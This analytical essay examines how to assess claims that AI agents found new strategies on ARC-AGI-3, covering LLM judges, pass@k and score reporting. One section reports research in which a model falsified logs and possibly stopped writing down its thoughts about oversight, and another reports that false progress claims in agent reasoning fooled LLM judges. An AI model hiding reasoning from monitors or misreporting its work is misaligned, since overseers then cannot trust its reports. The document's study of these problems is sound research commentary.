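A model can also pass a test by memorising the exceptions. Rodionov let agents override individual visual details that they could not explain, but the program reported each override as a warning. An assessor who reads an agent's code should look for special cases like these, because a simulation full of them may capture very little of how the game works.

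Agents sometimes run such tests themselves. In s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed its past moves in its own simulation and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. The model then revised a rule it had got wrong. Changing a rule after a failed prediction is better evidence that the rule guided the agent than stating it confidently.

The island agents show why the choice of test matters. One noticed that blocks thrown during a jump went higher, and proposed that they inherited the thrower's velocity. It correctly predicted that a block thrown while falling would not go as far. Repeating the jump would have confirmed the effect without testing the explanation. In another case, an agent compared measurements that were not comparable and concluded that a ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation contained no aerodynamics.

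Assessors can test the description by checking whether it helps a reader predict the agent's moves. They give one reader the description and the opening frame of a later level, and give a second reader only the frame, since some moves are obvious without the description. Both readers predict the agent's moves, and the assessors compare the predictions with the replay. The description is informative only if the first reader's predictions are clearly more accurate.

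Changing one rule tests the description even more sharply. If the designer of ar25 secretly moved the mirror two columns to the right, an agent that kept using the old equation would misplace every image by four columns. The assessor could then see how many moves the agent took to correct its aim and whether it rewrote the equation. If its moves improved while the written rule stayed the same, the agent was probably not using the rule to choose them. If it rewrote the rule but kept making the old error, it had a correct description but was not using it.

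### What visible reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can be an incomplete guide even when the model does not intend to hide anything. In March 2026, OpenAI described how the reasoning of its model o3 had changed during reinforcement learning. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to refer to whatever was monitoring or grading the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. In some cases, they could not tell from the reasoning why the model had misbehaved.

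A model can also stop writing down some of its reasoning. On a test of whether a model would falsify a log, explicit thoughts about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples late in one stage of training to 2.7% in the released model. Misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped having such thoughts or had learned not to write them down.

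These findings suggest working out what a model's terms mean from how it uses them. A word like "hub" in Astra's notes should refer to the same object each time, and the moves that follow should fit that meaning. The findings concern reasoning about oversight, so they don't show that Opus 5's algebra or Astra's shorthand is misleading. A model has little reason to hide how it solves a puzzle.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

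LLM judges are attractive when traces are long, and they can be useful for comparing models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had an LLM judge score how well ten models made predictions while planning experiments. The judge's ranking of the models correlated strongly with those of two human annotators (0.86 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). But averaging over many traces cancels out errors that matter when a judge reads only one, as with ar25.

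Locating an event precisely is much harder. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked several models, including GPT-6 Astra, to identify the step at which an agent went wrong. Four main judges agreed on the exact step in only 3 of 57 runs, although at least two were within one step of each other in 56. It is therefore safer to claim that Opus 5 had its equation "by level 2" than to name an exact frame.

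The judges also fell into two groups, one that tended to place the mistake early and one that placed it late or found none. Models from the same family agreed with each other more often, so using two of them would make the result look more reliable than it was. An assessor should choose judges from different companies, preferably not including the company whose model is being tested.

Simple agreement rates can exaggerate reliability too. In *AgentLTL* (2026), an LLM judge and an automatic measure agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces about whether the agent's answer rested on evidence it had gathered. However, the judge said yes for only 6.4% of answers, and the measure for 20.9%. Two raters giving those proportions of verdicts at random would agree this often:

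0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 = 75.4%

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved. Here they agreed 77.6% of the time, and chance alone would produce 75.4%, so kappa is (77.6 − 75.4)/(100 − 75.4), or 0.09, which is barely better than chance. Two judges looking for a rare insight in hundreds of frames would have the same problem, since they would agree on nearly every frame simply because nothing happened there.

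An agent's own account of its actions can also mislead judges. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning in records of web tasks but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one example, the agent picked 31 March instead of 30 March, and the rewritten reasoning said it had selected the correct date. The judge changed its verdict from failure to success. False claims of progress misled judges more than a confident tone did. Warning judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be harder to fool.

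The judge's instructions also matter. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a judge that saw only the request and the final reply missed faults that the same model could find when told to check each step. A judge that checks every step can still miss faults. When *C2-Faith* (2026) planted illogical steps in mathematical solutions, only 79.8% of them were caught by all three judges.

A judge should have to cite a frame and an action for every claim it makes about a game. Running the judge once with the agent's notes and once with only the frames and actions would show how much of its account depends on what the agent wrote. The judge should not know which model played or, where possible, whether that model won. *Lessons from Luck* notes that people judge decisions by their outcomes, and a judge that knows the score was 100 may see brilliance in ordinary moves. Planting a few known errors in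 other traces would show how many of them the judge misses.

### Tests published for Opus 5 and Astra

ARC Prize and Anthropic have published descriptions of how the two models played, but almost none of the tests needed to check those descriptions.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | One LLM judge on one game | Selected examples from three games |
| Deleting or corrupting notes | None | None, though the two harnesses preserve different information |
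| Giving the notes to another model | None | None |
| Changing a rule | None | None |
| Predicting later frames or moves | None | Astra's own checks in tu93, with no published accuracy |

The deletion test would be fairly easy to run for Opus 5 on ar25. Because the game is deterministic, an assessor could replay the recorded moves up to the start of level 3 and let the model continue from there. Some runs would keep the original notes, some would replace the equation with irrelevant text, and some would replace it with an equation that was wrong by two columns. Thirty runs would cost at most about $5,500 at the rate implied by ARC Prize's spending limit. If Opus 5 placed its pieces two columns off whenever it had the wrong equation, it was using the equation to choose its moves. If it played equally well with all three sets of notes, the algebra probably just described a strategy it was carrying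 out some other way, or was something it could work out again when needed.

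## Deciding whether the strategy is new

A strategy is new only in comparison with something else. An assessor can compare it with how people play, how earlier models played, or what the same model could do before its last stage of training. Whether the strategy counts as new often depends on which comparison the assessor makes. For example, a method that people learn at school may be new to language models. The model may also have been able to use a method before its last stage of training, even if no earlier model had used it.

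### Compared with people

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in a five-game match. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than is conventional for that kind of move. The move astonished Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game.

AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human moves from records of strong players' games, and it gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. This probability is a simple measure of novelty that doesn't depend on commentators' memories. But most bad moves are improbable too. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have picked move 37 about 30 times as often as the network predicted a human would. An assessor therefore needs separate evidence that a surprising move was good.

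The probability of one move also says little about the idea behind it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it evaluates a position. Their method had four steps:

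1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions tend to involve knowledge that the program acquired late in training.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. For each concept, they looked for a simple direction v along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the worse ones at every step. In symbols, v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the two lines.
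3. They tested whether each concept was useful by teaching it to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which initially agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They tested for novelty by comparing activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with activations on the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

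Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters, and nearly all the rest failed the usefulness filter. The novelty filter is also weaker, because passing it shows only that AlphaZero's games express a concept better than a sample of human games does. A person may still have used the concept.

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A correct answer was the move that AlphaZero preferred. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

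| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had used that control when teaching the earlier version of the program. Part of the improvement may therefore come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles in the second set.

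One of the puzzles shows how a new idea can be made of familiar parts. A grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the good square. Human players often provoke pawn moves like this, but Schut and colleagues considered the plan behind this one potentially new, because the advanced pawn made a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

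The reflection equation that Claude Opus 5 used in ar25 is not new to humans, since it is ordinary school geometry. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 beat four of its five newly solved games at or above human level. But that measures efficiency, and a player can use a familiar idea very efficiently.

### Compared with earlier models

The claim that Opus 5 formulated reflection equations "for the first time" comes from The Decoder. ARC Prize's results page doesn't mention the equations, and Anthropic describes them without saying this was the first time. Readers can check the claim against what earlier models did in the same game.

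| Model | Progress in ar25 | Use of the mirror rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not published | Named the mirror effect but did not commit to it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Level 1 in 136 actions | Never stated the rule, according to ARC Prize's June account |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Level 1 in 24 actions | Stated the rule by frame 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | All eight levels in 294 actions | Had an equation by level 2 and a two-dimensional version by level 8 |

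The idea of reflection was clearly not new. ARC Prize quotes Opus 4.8's note that one piece had moved three columns left and the other three columns right, with "mirror reflections about col 31". The note is enough to calculate where the image will be while the mirror stays in place. Opus 5 may have been the first to write the rule as an equation, but Opus 4.8 had already written the same information in words.

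Opus 4.8 also used the rule efficiently. ARC Prize gave Opus 4.7 a score of 0.15% on ar25. The first level counts for 1/36 of the score in an eight-level game. If that 0.15% comes from the 136-action run, the human baseline for the level must be 32 actions, since (32/136)²/36 = 0.15%. Opus 4.8's 24 actions would then have beaten the baseline.

Even the next step was not entirely new, since ARC Prize's May account describes Opus 4.7 discovering at step 227, on the second level, that the player could move the mirror. The model then invented rules about punching holes and flipping shapes, and got no further. GPT-5.5's remark about the mirror came from an analysis-mode run, so it doesn't show that the model had the idea in its scored run.

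The generalisation to two dimensions is more likely to be new, but the comparison is unfair to the older models. Opus 4.8 cannot have finished ar25 under ARC Prize's conditions, because GPT-5.6 Sol's win a month later was the first verified completion of any game. A model that never reaches a level cannot show what it would do there. For a fair comparison, an assessor could replay Opus 5's moves up to the start of level 8 and let Opus 4.8 continue from there, with notes on the one-dimensional rule. If Opus 4.8 worked out the two-dimensional version, it was already capable of the generalisation.

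Reliability is the best-supported difference. Finishing eight levels requires a model to keep a consistent theory throughout the game, and small improvements on each level compound. Raising a model's chance of passing each level from 70% to 95% raises its chance of finishing all eight from 6% to 66%. A model could go from almost never beating a game to usually beating it without any new ideas. ARC Prize describes Opus 4.8 clearing three levels of dc22, another public game, and then using about 490 actions on the fourth while it cycled through five theories that contradicted one another. Opus 5's record on ar25 looks like an improvement on this weakness, although it is only one game.

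A proper search for earlier examples would have to include models that aren't in the table. According to figures that The Decoder attributes to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Fable-class models had scored around 20%, although the official record was still Sol's 7.8%. The Fable-class traces are the first place to look, because those models were much closer to Opus 5 in ability than Opus 4.8 was.

Results from other harnesses make the claim of a first even less likely. According to Zeng and colleagues' figures, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had already completed all but at most one of the public games in a harness where the agent writes a program to predict each frame. Unless ar25 was the exception, an older model had probably already written the reflection rule as code. However, that harness required a program, whereas Opus 5 apparently turned to algebra without being asked, which may be the newest thing about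 its play.

### Compared with the same model before training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning. If the base model could already win a game occasionally, the later training may only have made an existing strategy more reliable.

To find out, researchers give the base model many attempts and estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate it. The model makes n attempts, of which c succeed, and the estimate is:

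pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts chosen at random all failed.

Suppose a base model wins a game in 2 of 200 runs. Its pass@1 is 1%. For k = 100, the fraction simplifies to:

(100 × 99)/(200 × 199) = 24.9%

So pass@100 is about 75%. The same model almost always fails if it gets one try and usually succeeds if it gets a hundred.

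Putting an observed success rate of 1% into the formula for independent attempts gives a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success in 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues show that this method gives too low a figure on average. They used 200 attempts per problem to estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for k up to 100. They also found that the best sampling setting depends on k. One of their models did best with fairly predictable output when it had one attempt and with more varied output when it had 100, so a comparison at a single setting can favour one model over another.

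The estimator removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. With two successes in 200 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, which gives a pass@100 between 11% and 97%. Averaging over hundreds of problems makes the estimate much more precise, but for a single game it remains rough. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the attempts must be independent draws from the same model. They are not independent if the agent keeps notes from one run to the next.

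### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table shows one model's results on mathematics problems it had not trained on.

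| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of a single attempt but slightly reduced the share of problems the model could solve at all. Of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. But on a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model never did.

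A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound solution. The programming results also suggest that the model's success is not just luck, because it is very hard to pass a full set of software tests by guessing.

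Their evidence that the trained models' solutions already existed in the base models is weaker. It rests partly on a comparison, covering only two problems, of how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's responses. They also left open whether longer training, or training in interactive environments, would give a different result.

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) was a prominent reply to Yue and colleagues. The researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed to solve in any number of attempts. On this view, the models Yue and colleagues tested had not been trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of task.

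Results from 2026 suggest that the answer depends on when researchers measure and where they start:

- *Ring-Zero* (2026) followed a model with a trillion parameters during reinforcement learning. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising.
- In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When the model had first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more consistent.
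- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one run in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do, but a fall of that size could be a single problem in a set of 30.

A base model may fail because it runs out of room to finish its answer, so *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. A gain that passes this test may still not be new, since a base model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would get all eight wrong 43% of the time.

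A controlled experiment explains why rare successes matter so much. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In the games, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is more likely to work than trying the key again. The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, then applied reinforcement learning.

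The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the model had an even chance of learning the switch during a training run when the expected number of groups containing a win with the hammer was about 35. The chance was about one in ten when the expected number was 10, and about nine in ten when it was 80.

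When the switch made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. But with four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch in the 1 in 232 case, so the apparent limit was mostly due to too little practice.

Pass@N is the chance that a group of N attempts contains at least one success. If a base model succeeds 1% of the time and trains in groups of eight, it will need about 450 groups to get 35 that contain a success. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 44,000. The threshold of 35 comes from small models in a simple game and changed with the training method, so these figures should not be applied directly to a model like Opus 5. The need for some successes is likely to hold more widely, because a reward for winning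 can't reinforce a strategy that never wins.

Training can still produce behaviour that it never directly rewarded. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of switching tools from its experience with the other obstacles. A model might likewise learn from many training games to look for hidden rules, and then find a rule that none of those games contained.

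### Long games

Most of these studies tested models on problems with a single answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested agents that act over many turns. Unlike Yue and colleagues, they found that the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, across four interactive tasks.

Much of the trained agents' improvement came from recovering after errors. Given the same situation, a trained agent chose the better action in only 42.8% of cases in a grid game and 46.8% in a coding task, but in about two-thirds of cases after researchers inserted a mistake. The improvement shrank or disappeared when the agents had only a few turns.

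Zhu and colleagues also found that most of the trained agent's individual actions were fairly plausible under the base model, but that the base model was far less likely to produce its complete runs. This is unsurprising because errors compound over long tasks. An agent that makes the right choice 90% of the time will make 100 right choices in a row about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it will do so about 37% of the time. In a long game, better consistency can therefore look like a completely new ability, even when pass@k is measured with thousands of attempts.

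Small changes can also have large effects on reasoning within a single answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model solve competition problems, but replaced its preferred next word or word fragment with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed only about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of that gain.

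This is good evidence that the base model could produce most of the solution when steered at the right moments. But each replacement affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, so it doesn't follow that the trained model added only 4% of the solution. Zhang and colleagues note that the combined system's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

### What large-k tests cannot show

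A model that fails in a large number of attempts may still have a nonzero chance of success. A rise in pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds, also doesn't show whether training produced a new strategy or made an existing one more likely. If training increased the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500 per attempt, pass@1024 would rise from 19% to 87%, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

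If the test is taken to its limit, almost nothing would count as new. AlphaGo's training began with a network that imitated human players, and that network gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand draws from it would have had a 63% chance of producing the move at least once, so by the large-k standard, a move famous for its originality was already within the network's reach. But the network could not have distinguished the move from the many bad ones to which it gave the same low probability, and AlphaGo's achievement was to identify it as a good move.

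In practice, it matters a great deal whether a strategy works once in a thousand attempts or nine times in ten, because an agent in a game or on a real computer network rarely gets a thousand attempts. Even when it does, someone has to recognise the one that worked.

Large-k tests also count wins without showing how the model won. A base model might beat ar25 once in 200 runs by trial and error, while the trained model beats it by calculation. An assessor who looked only at pass@k could conclude that training had just made the model more reliable. To avoid this mistake, the assessor can read the traces and count the runs in which the model used the new strategy. Applying the pass@k estimator to that count gives the probability that the strategy appears at least once in k attempts.

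The result also depends on which earlier version of the model is used as the starting point. A base model may fail only because it can't follow the format that a harness requires. Comparing the final model with a version that has learned to follow instructions, but has not yet had reinforcement learning, would avoid that problem. However, this comparison would leave out anything the model learned between the base version and the instruction-following one, so the assessor should state which version served as the starting point.

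Only Anthropic can make this comparison for Opus 5, because outsiders don't have access to the model's earlier versions. It could start the final version and one from before reinforcement learning at level 8 of ar25, with the same record of moves, and run each 200 times. If the earlier version worked out the two-dimensional reflection in two runs and the final version did so in 180, reinforcement learning would have made a rare strategy dependable. If the earlier version never worked it out, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so Anthropic could conclude that the strategy was rare before reinforcement learning, but not that it was absent.

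## Reporting a first solve

Few readers open the trace of a first solve. Most learn about it from a developer's announcement or a news story, which may leave out the conditions that limit the claim. The claim about Claude Opus 5's algebra grew stronger over several retellings.

### How the Opus 5 claim grew

ARC Prize had a language model read the transcript of one game, ar25, and shared the analysis with Anthropic. In the system card, Anthropic named the source of the analysis and included the model's criticisms as well as its praise. Anthropic did not say why ARC Prize picked ar25 or whether it was among the five newly beaten games, so ar25 could be the one game that GPT-5.6 Sol had already completed.

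On its results page, ARC Prize described the five wins as evidence of "strong logical reasoning" and did not mention the algebra. That claim is broader than the judge's, which was about play in a single game.

The Decoder then combined the two accounts, reporting that Opus 5 had behaved in a way researchers hadn't seen from a model before and had formulated reflection equations "for the first time". It cited X as its source, so the stronger wording may have come from a post by ARC Prize. Renascence's *Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3*, a briefing based on The Decoder's article, went further and announced a shift in AI from pattern-matching to "genuine logical reasoning".

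The table shows which qualifications the first three accounts included.

| Qualification | Anthropic's system card | ARC Prize's results page | The Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM judge wrote the analysis | Yes | No mention of the analysis | No |
| The analysis covered one game | Yes | No mention of the analysis | No |
| The judge also had criticisms | Yes | No mention of the analysis | No |
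| The 30.2% came from the semi-private set | Yes | No | No |
| The five new wins were on public games | No mention of the wins | Yes | Yes |
| ARC Prize tested only High effort | Yes | Yes | No |

The Decoder also covered Guanghan Ning's Witness results, Gregory Kamradt's reply and the outside systems that may already have passed the benchmark. Its readers therefore learned more about possible practice than Anthropic's readers did, but less about how weak the evidence for the strategy was.

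The most serious change was adding "for the first time", because nobody has published the search of earlier traces needed to support that claim. In June, ARC Prize itself had described Opus 4.8 deriving the reflection rule. In September, ARC Prize described GPT-6 Astra's shorthand and added that it had "seen similar behavior in other models". A similar remark in July would have made the claim of a first much harder to repeat.

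### Astra's launch

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% score in its opening section. A table further down listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2% in the same row. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI said that its own harness had changed two settings and that these changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

The row and the footnote omitted Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness and the fact that the other two scores came from ARC Prize's minimal interface. The row made Astra's score look more than three times as high as Opus 5's, when it was about twice as high under similar conditions.

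The announcement also combined results from two of Astra's runs. The 99.9% score comes from the run at high effort. OpenAI also quoted Kamradt as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that figure comes from the run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort setting. Choosing the best score makes little difference here, since Astra's six scores with the adapter average 98.3%, but a reader should be able to tell which run each number comes from.

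Even careful reporters can attribute a figure to the wrong run. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) gave the harness, effort setting and cost for both scores, but appeared to attribute the 96% figure to the high-effort run.

ARC Prize reported the result better in its own post. It put both scores in the first line of the summary, listed every effort setting, and gave a game and frame number for each example of Astra's notes, so anyone can look them up in the replays. It also wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI (artificial general intelligence). Some journalists followed its example. On launch day, Buntz (2026) put the lower score first in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

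The label was missing again in November, when the headline of a Brazilian news report, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), gave the new model's 100% without mentioning a harness. The report's first sentence called the model the first to reach that score. OpenAI opened its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, with professional work and lower token use. In December, Faisal reported the 100% and explained that it required a special test setup.

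The Astra announcement also contains a good example of how to report a first, because readers can compare the result with the earlier record and check the proof. OpenAI wrote that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The company also gave the long-standing bound of 246, credited Julia Stadlmann with the recent improvement to 240, and released the proof with an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

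Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores on model cards in 2025, according to ARC Prize. But a score doesn't explain how the model got it. ARC Prize publishes two labelled scores, which gives readers the same basic information for Gemini 4 Argon as for Astra.

### The metrics that OpenAI revised

OpenAI revised Astra's results, and reports of the changes circulated after the launch. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) correctly attributed the changes to OpenAI, but TNW's search-engine description of the article attributed them to ARC Prize.

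OpenAI published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it with different figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes from archived copies of the page. The last column below comes from a later version of the page.

| Measure and model | First version | After republication | Later version |
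|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Exploiting recent software flaws, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
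| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Several changes initially made Astra look better, but only one of them lasted, a 0.2-point rise in coding. The lasting changes to the health scores favoured Anthropic's models. This looks more like confusion than a successful attempt to improve Astra's standing, although many people first read the page while the figures more favourable to Astra were online.

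The ARC-AGI-3 score changed before publication. A draft for journalists gave 98.6%, while the later page gives 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's adapter scores at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI probably replaced one run with a better one. (Forlini saw 99.99% on the live page, which may have been a typing error.)

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate. It also said it withdrew the page for reasons unrelated to the scores. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, objected that OpenAI gave barely any details about its hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether chance could explain a change from 4.2% to 2%.

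Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, since the model version, harness and grading can all change just before a launch. He wanted companies to explain what had changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. An explanation of a few lines would have spared reporters from comparing archived pages.

### The correction to the Opus 4.5 system card

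Anthropic keeps a dated list of changes at the front of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and on 24 November 2025 it used the list to correct two mistakes about ARC-AGI-1. It had written that it trained the model only on the benchmark's public training tasks, but it had combined the public training and test tasks, reshuffled them and used a new split. A chart had also shown scores on the public test tasks, which Anthropic replaced with ARC Prize's semi-private scores.

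Together, the mistakes could have badly misled a reader, because the chart showed results on tasks the model might have been trained on, while the text implied it had not seen them. Anthropic added that all its reported numbers came from the semi-private set, but that can't have been true of the original chart.

The correct score, 80.0% on semi-private tasks, is still good evidence that Opus 4.5 could solve puzzles it had not seen. Disclosing that it trained on ARC puzzles lets readers distinguish its result from the same score by a model that had not. By François Chollet's definition, that other model would be more intelligent, because it would have reached the same skill with less relevant experience.

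In the same card, Anthropic described a problem from AIME, a school mathematics competition, in which Opus 4.5 arrived at the fraction 27903/32768 and had to add the numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably memorised the answer, and warned that contamination might have inflated the model's AIME score of 92.77%.

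The ARC-AGI-3 part of the Opus 5 system card contains no comparable statement. Anthropic's general description of the training data lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Readers can't tell from this list whether the model practised heavily on the public games or not at all. They would learn more about the July first solves from a sentence saying which it was than from a more precise score.

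### Verified and self-reported scores

ARC Prize runs two leaderboards, and a claim to be first can depend on which one the reader consults. The verified leaderboard contains results that ARC Prize produced or checked itself. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what other teams report about their own systems, mostly on public tasks, after only a light review. ARC Prize says it keeps the two separate because outside results often differ in their tasks and prompts.

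By 24 July 2026, the community leaderboard included these scores on the 25 public games:

| System | Score | Date of entry |
|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | 1 July |
| NOOA | 85.1% | 9 July |
| Rodionov's baseline1 | 99.0% | 15 July |
| Retrodict | 99.9% | 19 July |

Retrodict, by Ryan Brown, is a language model agent that must check its theories against every recorded frame before it makes more moves. It could not score 99.9% with a game unfinished, so if Brown's score is right, Retrodict had completed all 25 games, including all five of Opus 5's, five days before Opus 5 came out.

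ARC Prize's statement that no model had previously beaten those five games is still true under its own test conditions. But the results page does not state those conditions, so only readers who already know how ARC Prize tests models would know that they apply.

The verified leaderboard can also mislead. ARC Prize writes in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, although every Astra run cost more. It also marks tasks as incorrect when a model did not produce a complete set of results. An unfinished test can therefore look like a failure, and a later model that completes the same task can look like the first one capable of it.

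The sources also differ in who did the testing and what outsiders can inspect.

| Report | Who ran the test | Who chose the example | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Opus 5 | ARC Prize | ARC Prize supplied one game | ARC Prize published replays of the public games |
| OpenAI on Astra | Not stated, but the score matches ARC Prize's | No example of play | None in the announcement |
| ARC Prize on Astra | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | Public replays, with frame numbers for the notes |
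| Community leaderboard | Each team | Each team | Depends on the team |

Testing by an outside organisation is a safeguard, but ARC Prize has reasons to want its benchmark to look important, and it accepts donations from AI companies. Its testing policy requires it to disclose donors and bars staff with an interest in a company from decisions about that company's results. An academic panel reviews the methods, though not individual results. These measures would not catch someone reading too much into a trace, so a second reader from outside ARC Prize would be useful for any claim about a new strategy.

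### Standards and legal duties

Developers have no common standard for reporting a first solve. The closest standards concern dangerous capabilities. Researchers proposed one of these, STREAM, in 2025 for reports on chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should describe the test, the grading, their efforts to get the model's best performance, and the human baseline. All of this would also be useful in a report on a game.

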